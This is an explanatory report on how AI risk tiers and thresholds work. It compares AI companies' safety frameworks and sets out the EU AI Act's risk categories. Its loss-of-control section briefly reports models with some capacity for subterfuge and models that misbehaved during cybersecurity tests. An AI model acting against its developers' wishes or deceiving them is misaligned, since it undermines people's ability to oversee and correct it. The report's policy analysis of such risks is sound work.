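# Harmonizing AI risk tiers across company safety frameworks and regulations

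## What is an AI risk tier, and what follows when a model crosses into one?

An AI risk tier is a level on a scale of danger for AI models, with a set of safeguards or duties assigned to it in advance. The companies that build the most capable models use tiers to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. Governments use them to decide which developers must run tests, file reports or take other precautions. A model moves from one tier to the next when it crosses a threshold. The scale is meant to track harm, and *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers as categories of expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In practice, most scales track something easier to measure, which varies from scale to scale.

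### From a test result to a duty

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a chatbot, and its only worry is that the model might help an untrained person break into the computers that run a town's waterworks. Before testing the model, Larch publishes a rule that the model enters the upper of its two risk tiers if it raises an untrained person's chance of success by ten percentage points or more. In that tier, Larch must vet its customers, monitor conversations for signs of an attack, and secure the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that a thief could copy and run.

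Larch then builds a replica of the network and recruits 200 volunteers with no hacking experience. All of them get a search engine, and half also get the model. Five of the 100 people without the model break in, compared with twenty of the 100 who have it. The model's uplift is the difference, fifteen percentage points. This is above the threshold of ten, so the safeguards are now required.

A company has to set the rule before it sees the result. If Larch had seen the fifteen points first, it would have had a commercial reason to find them tolerable. The rule also has to be specific. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. By that standard, a threshold should read "ten points on this test" rather than "significant help to attackers."

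Larch may still be able to release the model after it crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a first threshold for what the model could enable without extra safeguards and a second for the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place. So Larch now hires skilled attackers to try to get past its vetting and monitoring, and it releases the model only if they fail often enough. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, Larch does not release the model.

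Either the developer or a regulator can choose the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which the developer chooses any combination of safeguards that reduces total risk to an acceptable level. Under a stricter alternative, a regulator mandates particular measures regardless of cost. A risk budget gives developers more room to devise new safeguards, but somebody has to verify how much each one reduces risk.

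Larch's result is also uncertain. With a hundred people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. The true uplift may be below ten, and a model that scored seven could have a true uplift above ten. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend safety buffers, with wider ones for poor measurements and for higher tiers. Larch might start its safeguards at five points. It also has to reassess the model if, six months after release, someone finds a way to defeat the monitoring or new software makes the model better at hacking.

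Names for these parts vary. Google, for example, calls a capability threshold a "critical capability level." From here on, this report uses the following definitions.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Risk tier | A level on a scale of danger, with safeguards or duties set in advance for that level |
| Threshold | The point at which a model moves from one tier to the next |
| Capability threshold | A threshold that depends on what a model can do |
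| Compute threshold | A threshold that depends on the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training |
| Uplift | The extra success a person has at a harmful task with a model's help, against a stated baseline |
| Hazard | A thing's capacity to cause harm |
| Risk | Hazard combined with exposure and likelihood |
| Expected harm | The probability of a harm multiplied by its size, added up over the ways it could happen |
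| Safety framework | A company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does at each threshold |
| Systemic risk | In the EU AI Act, the large-scale risk attributed to the most capable general-purpose models |

### What a scale measures, and what it classifies

Instead of testing with volunteers, Larch could have measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it without running any dangerous test. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that developers should be able to contest this presumption quickly. But compute is a crude guide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that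 better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with little compute, while a large model may have only harmless abilities. It recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

Capability, which Larch did measure, is the most common basis for thresholds in company frameworks. A third kind of scale grades a model by its intended use, so Larch's chatbot might rank low as a homework tutor and high as a controller of water pumps. Much of the EU AI Act sorts AI this way. Such a scale works well for judging the risk of accidents and unfair decisions in a known setting, but it is a poor guide when a customer lies about the setting.

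Expected harm is the most direct measure and the hardest to obtain. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. The Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement among its experts that different thresholds should serve different purposes and rest on different metrics. On that view, a compute scale can select models for testing and a capability scale can determine their safeguards. Treating a level on one scale as a level on the other causes problems.

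Scales also differ in what they assign to a tier. It may be the model itself, meaning the trained weights, or the deployed system, which is the model together with its filters, its tools and its rules on who may log in. It may also be one use of that system, or the developer, as in laws that reserve some duties for companies above a certain size. Larch's chatbot, for example, remains in the upper tier as a model after Larch adds its safeguards, because the weights have not changed, but it may drop to the lower tier as a deployed system. A scale for uses would place a hospital that uses the chatbot to draft letters and a utility that uses it to run pumps in different tiers. If the scale is for developers, a start-up and a large company could owe different duties for identical models.

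### Why a capability is only a stand-in for risk

Larch's volunteers measured a hazard. The risk depends also on how many people attempt an attack, what defenses they meet and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from each route to an attack as a product:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm a model adds is the product of these three with the model minus the product without it, summed over all routes.

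Suppose that forty untrained people a year attack a waterworks and that each success costs $2 million. Without the model, 5% succeed, so the expected harm is 40 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $4 million a year. With the model, 20% succeed, and the expected harm rises by $12 million to $16 million. If another forty people also try because the model exists, the increase is $28 million, even though the volunteers' scores are unchanged.

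The terms of release matter just as much. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 when the public can use a model through the company's servers. The factor falls below 1 when the company restricts access, and it can rise above 1 when the company publishes the weights, because users can then strip out the safeguards and retrain the model. If Larch's vetting cuts exposure to a quarter, the added $12 million becomes $3 million. If the threshold were $10 million in added expected harm, Larch's model would cross it when open to the public but not when limited to vetted customers. Under Larch's own ten-point rule, the model is in the upper tier either way.

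Real thresholds differ in the same way. Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold of April 2025, which depends on what a model can do, with Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025, which is based on added expected harm. They concluded that a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

Companies still have a decent reason to prefer capability thresholds. Larch has measured only one number in the waterworks calculation, P, and only in a replica. The rest are guesses, and it is easy to argue around a threshold based on guesses. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds a compromise between compute, which is simple to count but remote from harm, and risk, which is close to harm but hard to estimate. But two models in the same capability tier can pose very different risks. A capability test also gives only a lower bound,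 since the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. And Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observed in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that company frameworks often don't state how a capability would lead to harm.

Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on the baseline someone chooses. Larch compared its model with a search engine. If a rival sells a model a year later with which 18 volunteers in 100 break in, Larch's model still adds fifteen points over the search engine but only two over what anyone can already buy. With the rival's model as the baseline, Larch's model would drop out of the upper tier.

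According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline gives a steady standard but can handicap a careful developer once others have released similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". Five models in succession, each four points better than the last, would raise the success rate from 5% to 25% without any of them crossing Larch's ten-point threshold. In June 2025 the Forum found both approaches in use. Anthropic made its first assessment of a model's risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools, including other AI models, did not already make possible. A measure of "uplift" is therefore incomplete without a named baseline and a date.

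### Where AI tiers came from

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its announcement described "AI Safety Levels" modeled loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials. The lowest level, ASL-1, covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, set stricter safeguards for ASL-3, and left ASL-4 undefined because it was too remote. Each level had an if-then structure, part of an approach that Anthropic credited to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework later in 2023.

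Biosafety levels are fairly stable, but Anthropic warned in 2023 that the AI safety levels (ASLs) it modeled on them would need rapid revision. Anyone comparing tiers needs to know the date of an "ASL-3" label, because Anthropic has since changed what "ASL" refers to. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term first covered both models and safeguards, but since version 2.0 of October 2024 it has covered only safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page in December, keeps the term for protections already in place. For more capable future models, it drops the fixed list of controls as "overly rigid" and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what a good argument looks like.

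On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made the practice a shared commitment by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if the remaining risk stayed below the threshold, and would not develop or deploy it at all if no mitigation could achieve that.

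The voluntary commitments did not prescribe a unit for thresholds. A signatory could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. One company could meet the commitments with a test like Larch's and another with a dollar figure, and neither would have to explain how the two related. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng called for thresholds that are "interoperable". According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Eighteen months later, Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with safety frameworks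 but still found no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk.

### Four forms of harmonization

Developers have a practical reason to want their scales to agree, because a company that holds back a model at its own threshold may lose ground to one with a looser threshold. Anthropic says this is why its 2026 policy separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also urges countries to harmonize their rules, including their standards of evidence. But "harmonize" can mean several things. For example, Larch might have a competitor, Alder, that grades its models from A to D on its own test.

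The most demanding form of harmonization is a single scale, where Larch and Alder adopt the same tiers, test and cutoffs and drop their old labels. Chemical regulators attempted something close to this with the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), although each country can leave parts out.

A common floor is less demanding. The two companies, or a regulator over both, agree that safeguards must begin at fifteen points of uplift at the latest, and Larch may keep its stricter threshold of ten. Anterola and colleagues base their definition of harmonization on such a floor and add a shared measurement procedure. The procedure is essential because fifteen points is not a common standard if each company picks its own volunteers and builds its own replica.

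A crosswalk leaves both companies' frameworks unchanged and matches their tiers in a table, where Larch's upper tier might correspond to Alder's C. This takes little effort, but it works only to the extent that the two scales rank models in the same order. If Alder grades by training compute, a small model that is good at hacking belongs in Larch's upper tier and Alder's A. A large but harmless model belongs in Larch's lower tier and Alder's D, so no table can match the tiers correctly for both models.

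Mutual recognition is more about accepting another regulator's decisions than matching its tier scale. Larch's home regulator tests the chatbot and places it in a tier, and a foreign regulator accepts that finding without repeating the test. Larch saves the cost of a second assessment, but the foreign regulator inherits any mistakes in the first. A more cautious regulator could accept only the test results, five successes in a hundred against twenty, and apply its own threshold.

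## How do the AI companies' own thresholds differ?

In their published frameworks, the large developers mostly watch for the same dangers, and several describe nearly the same first step toward a biological weapon. They differ more on who they assume is using the model, what they compare its help with, and what they must do once it crosses a threshold.

Anthropic states its current thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compiled the other companies' thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which includes version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, and either company's thresholds may have changed since METR compared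 them.

### What the frameworks share

METR searched the frameworks of twelve companies for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updates | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
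| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

These counts record only whether an element is present, so they don't measure how demanding it is. Two companies can both have "capability thresholds" even if one relies on benchmark scores, as xAI and Magic largely do, and the other on written descriptions. Microsoft prefers descriptions because they leave room for judgment while the science is still developing. The counts also reflect company policies at one point in time. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic rewrote its conditions for halting two months later.

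The companies don't all track the same dangers either. Nearly all of them track biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta and G42, an Emirati company, track only those two, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also track AI that automates AI research. Cohere is the outlier, with a framework that deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, so little in it can be matched to an OpenAI tier.

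The companies also disagree on how large a harm has to be. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in the word's plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. It comes closest to a number in its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so an attack that killed thousands could be severe by OpenAI's definition and still fall far below Anthropic's comparison.

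### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' wording comes closest to agreeing in this domain. The Anthropic rows below come from version 3.4, and the others from METR's compilation.

| Threshold | Wording | Capability or outcome | Baseline | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability | None stated | People with a basic technical background |
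| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such work | Capability | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, as an example | A well-resourced team |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Capability | Tools available in 2021 | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do the full engineering or synthesis without a human | Capability | None stated | An expert, or the model alone |
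| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome | No generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Microsoft, High | "meaningful uplift" toward a known or a novel weapon | Capability | None stated | A medium-skilled person for a known weapon, an expert for a novel one |
| Microsoft, Critical | "significantly lowers the barriers" to a known weapon, or helps with a highly dangerous novel one | Capability | None stated | A low-skilled person for a known weapon, an expert for a novel one |
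| Meta, Critical | "uniquely enable" one of several listed scenarios | Capability, tied to a listed outcome | What is possible without the model | Anyone from a small unskilled cell to a well-resourced group |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold are the most likely to match. Both concern a person with some technical training and an existing type of weapon. But Anthropic's threshold requires help with both making and deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's requires only help with making it. A model that is good at laboratory work but poor at planning an attack might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

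The labels are less reliable than the descriptions for comparing the companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a medium-skilled actor, so the same biology graduate could be a novice to OpenAI and medium-skilled to Microsoft. Both companies assign "High" to a model that helps that person, but their "Critical" tiers differ. Microsoft applies "Critical" to a model that makes it much easier for someone with little skill to create a known weapon, whereas OpenAI reserves it for novel threats and for models that can do the work alone.

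As in Larch's case, the baseline determines whether a rival's release can lower a model's tier. It can under Meta's wording, but not under OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's level 1, which have fixed baselines. Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to compare with the others because it depends on expected harm as well as what the model can do.

Anthropic has also changed its own thresholds. In version 2.2, of May 2025, the lower threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and did not require catastrophic potential. Version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons. The upper threshold used to concern help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026 it has concerned whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.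 A crosswalk from 2025 would already be wrong about both thresholds.

Even when a threshold's wording is fixed, companies need a lot of judgment to assign a tier from test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two automated tests in which a model plans how to acquire a dangerous virus. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company concluded that the model "may" have crossed the threshold for known weapons and applied the safeguards as if it had.

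The evidence on novel weapons was more mixed. Anthropic had outside experts rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, and one chemist gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five teams used AI to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The best team of non-specialists outscored one of the two specialist teams on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic still placed the model below the upper threshold, because it produced few original ideas and made errors that only experts would catch. That seems defensible, but another company could have interpreted the same results more cautiously.

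### Cyberattacks

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic identified the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a danger, but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". As Anterola and colleagues point out, the company dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without defining either. It has not restored the category in version 3.4. They conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold and that it tests models without a policy commitment to act on the results.

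When Anthropic removed cyber offense from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it already had tiers for cyber capabilities in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic wrote the framework to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, and included these tiers when it published the framework in December 2025.

| Threshold | Wording | Capability or outcome | Baseline |
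|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No cyber threshold | | |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, Tier 1 | Meaningful help with active operations that use known techniques, with humans still necessary at scale | Capability | None stated |
| Anthropic, compliance framework, Tier 2 | Complete and autonomous operations, with new offensive methods | Capability | None stated |
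| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Capability | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Capability | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, single level | Uplift that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome | No generative AI |

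None of these thresholds specifies an attacker the way the biological ones do. This may be because one capable person with a model could attack many targets at once, but it makes the thresholds harder to test, since anyone running a trial like Larch's needs to know whether to recruit beginners or professionals.

Anterola and colleagues judged OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level similar enough to harmonize, since both describe help with large attacks on defended targets. They thought a common upper level was not possible because no other company had an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic's Tier 2 looks fairly close to Critical, which weakens that conclusion. The lower levels are harder to match. A model reaches OpenAI's High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It could do either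 one and still need human help with a large campaign, which would leave it in Anthropic's Tier 1. High therefore seems to begin somewhere inside Tier 1, which a row in a crosswalk cannot show.

Tier 1 is wide enough to include Mythos 5.1. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a set of crashes in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's usual defenses removed, and the model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic kept the model in Tier 1 because the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability, but noted that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

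It also added safeguards that block many cyber tasks in Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. A comparison of tiers alone would not show this difference in protection.

### AI research and loss of control

Thresholds for AI research differ from the others because the danger is the speed of progress itself, not a particular attack. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues believe that a single floor for the rate of progress could cover the language of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

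Anthropic reached this wording after several attempts. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a "checkpoint" for further testing and added a threshold for AI research. It split the research threshold in March 2025, with a lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level research. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that lower level for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, without subjective assessments.

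The rewrite that month replaced both levels with one. In version 3.4, a model that automated junior researchers' work without doubling the pace of progress would not cross any threshold in this row, though Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible.

Anthropic can also meet the threshold before any existing model does, because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This happened in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In an amended share prospectus filed the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner notes, both can be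 true, since the first finding was about a model and the second was about the company. A table that lists only models would therefore have no place for the second finding.

The least standardized domain is loss of control, the risk that an AI system would act against its developer's wishes in ways that people cannot reverse. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues the wrong goals, and xAI and Naver list loss of control as a category. OpenAI tracks self-improvement in version 2 of its framework but has no separate category for loss of control.

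Unusually, Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems with some capacity for subterfuge that an organization relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not in a homework app. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models to meet the threshold already. In August 2026, after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low".

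Google DeepMind and NVIDIA also list manipulation as a risk, and Anthropic has tiers for it in its compliance framework but no threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the score fell in the Tier 2 range. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

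### What happens after a crossing

The same label can lead to different duties. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to release a High model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and requires security controls during development. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Meta has blunter rules for its three levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It releases a model at Moderate, does not release it at High, and stops development at Critical. "Do not release" may differ less from "release with safeguards" than it sounds, because safeguards that removed the uplift would presumably bring a Meta model down to Moderate. Meta also stops development at Critical only if it cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon's wording is looser.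 When a model crosses a threshold, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards", and METR found no conditions under which Amazon would halt development.

Anthropic has changed its thresholds less than what it commits to do when models reach them. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with separate plans for Anthropic itself and recommendations for the industry.

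A company's recommendations for the industry can differ widely from its own plans. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights to roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organization. Level 4 is meant to stop very capable attackers, such as well-funded states. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider set of uses. When it clarified ASL-3 security in 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers those measures are meant to stop.

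For its AI research threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and reports on the results with at least one outside reviewer. Version 3.4 requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross this threshold. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, and its own protections are worse. Neither rule applies if the race is close and some competitors are careless.

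Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause for other reasons. It did so on November 30, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic paused willingly, and a competitor or regulator would have struggled to predict that from its written thresholds.

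### How firm are the commitments?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to grade these documents, also found them hard to use for prediction. It scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, which cover identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

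Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies, for example, scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. In risk analysis, the combined best practices scored only 39%, which suggests that copying would help less there because no company does it well yet.

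Much of the trouble was vague language. Many companies said only that they "may consider" a pause, or promised to develop safeguards later without naming them. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. For loss of control, the companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards.

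These percentages have limits. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their grading criteria from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Different weights could change the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, that they graded the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that a document may not reflect what a company does. For example, Anthropic's extra cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 go beyond what the tier requires. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the policy that ranked first is no longer in force.

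Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. This result is less sensitive to the weights, and it matters most for harmonization because without a defined tolerance, two companies can agree on a threshold's wording but mean very different levels of risk. Anthropic found a related problem in its own policy. In March 2025, it dropped a plan to define each new safety level in advance because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

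## What do the risk categories in law measure?

Lawmakers have mostly left it to companies to decide how capable a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. The numbers in the laws measure the computing operations used in training, revenue, or the deaths and damage that make an event a catastrophe. None of the laws sets a capability threshold, such as Larch's ten points of uplift, for all developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but that consensus doesn't cover where the thresholds in those frameworks should be.

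The EU AI Act has the most elaborate categories. It classifies uses of AI on one scale and general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, on another.

### How the EU sorts uses

The scale for uses starts with practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk uses come next, and companies may sell AI for these if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Some other uses carry only a transparency duty. For example, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that a business offering a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. All other uses are minimal risk and carry almost no duties.

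A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside inspection under other EU laws. In both cases, legislators judged whole groups of uses in advance, and a company checks whether its product's intended purpose falls into one of them. Nobody calculates the expected harm of the particular system. A company can still argue that its version of a listed use poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

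Suppose a utility builds Larch's model into software that closes a valve when water pressure becomes dangerous. The software is high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of water, which is on the list. Software that schedules the pumps to save electricity is harder to classify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. According to its preamble, functions solely for optimizing performance are not safety functions. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a scheduler that could cut off a hospital's water might be high-risk.

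One product can fall into two of these categories, so they aren't strictly separate levels of risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk use and also has to identify itself as an AI.

The newest bans depend on a provider's safeguards as well as the use. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual, realistic intimate images of identifiable people. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. Better filters can therefore make an image generator legal, but they usually don't change the capability tier a company assigns to a system.

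The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Omnibus left in place the existing duties for general-purpose models. The timetable as of early December 2026 is as follows.

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Most bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the two new ones since December 2, 2026 |
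| Transparency duties | Apply since August 2, 2026. Generators of synthetic content already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | Requirements start on December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Requirements start on August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2, 2025, and the EU can enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |

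A company that sells hiring software can thus predict that its product will be high-risk, but it does not yet have to meet that tier's requirements. Even after December 2027, the requirements will not apply to systems that were already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Two companies selling nearly identical hiring tools could therefore have different duties because one launched a month earlier.

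### How the EU sorts general-purpose models

The scale for models has only two levels above ordinary software. All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or similar interests. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models. The definition doesn't specify how many deaths or how much financial loss would make a risk systemic.

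Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition simply because other models improved.

Since that definition is hard to apply directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the law as of July 27, 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets this condition or after it learns that the model will. A developer that has budgeted for a large training run may therefore have to send the notice before the run ends.

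The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, but must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Larch could, for example, submit the model's poor results on a broad set of tests, but evidence that its customer vetting works would presumably not be enough. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

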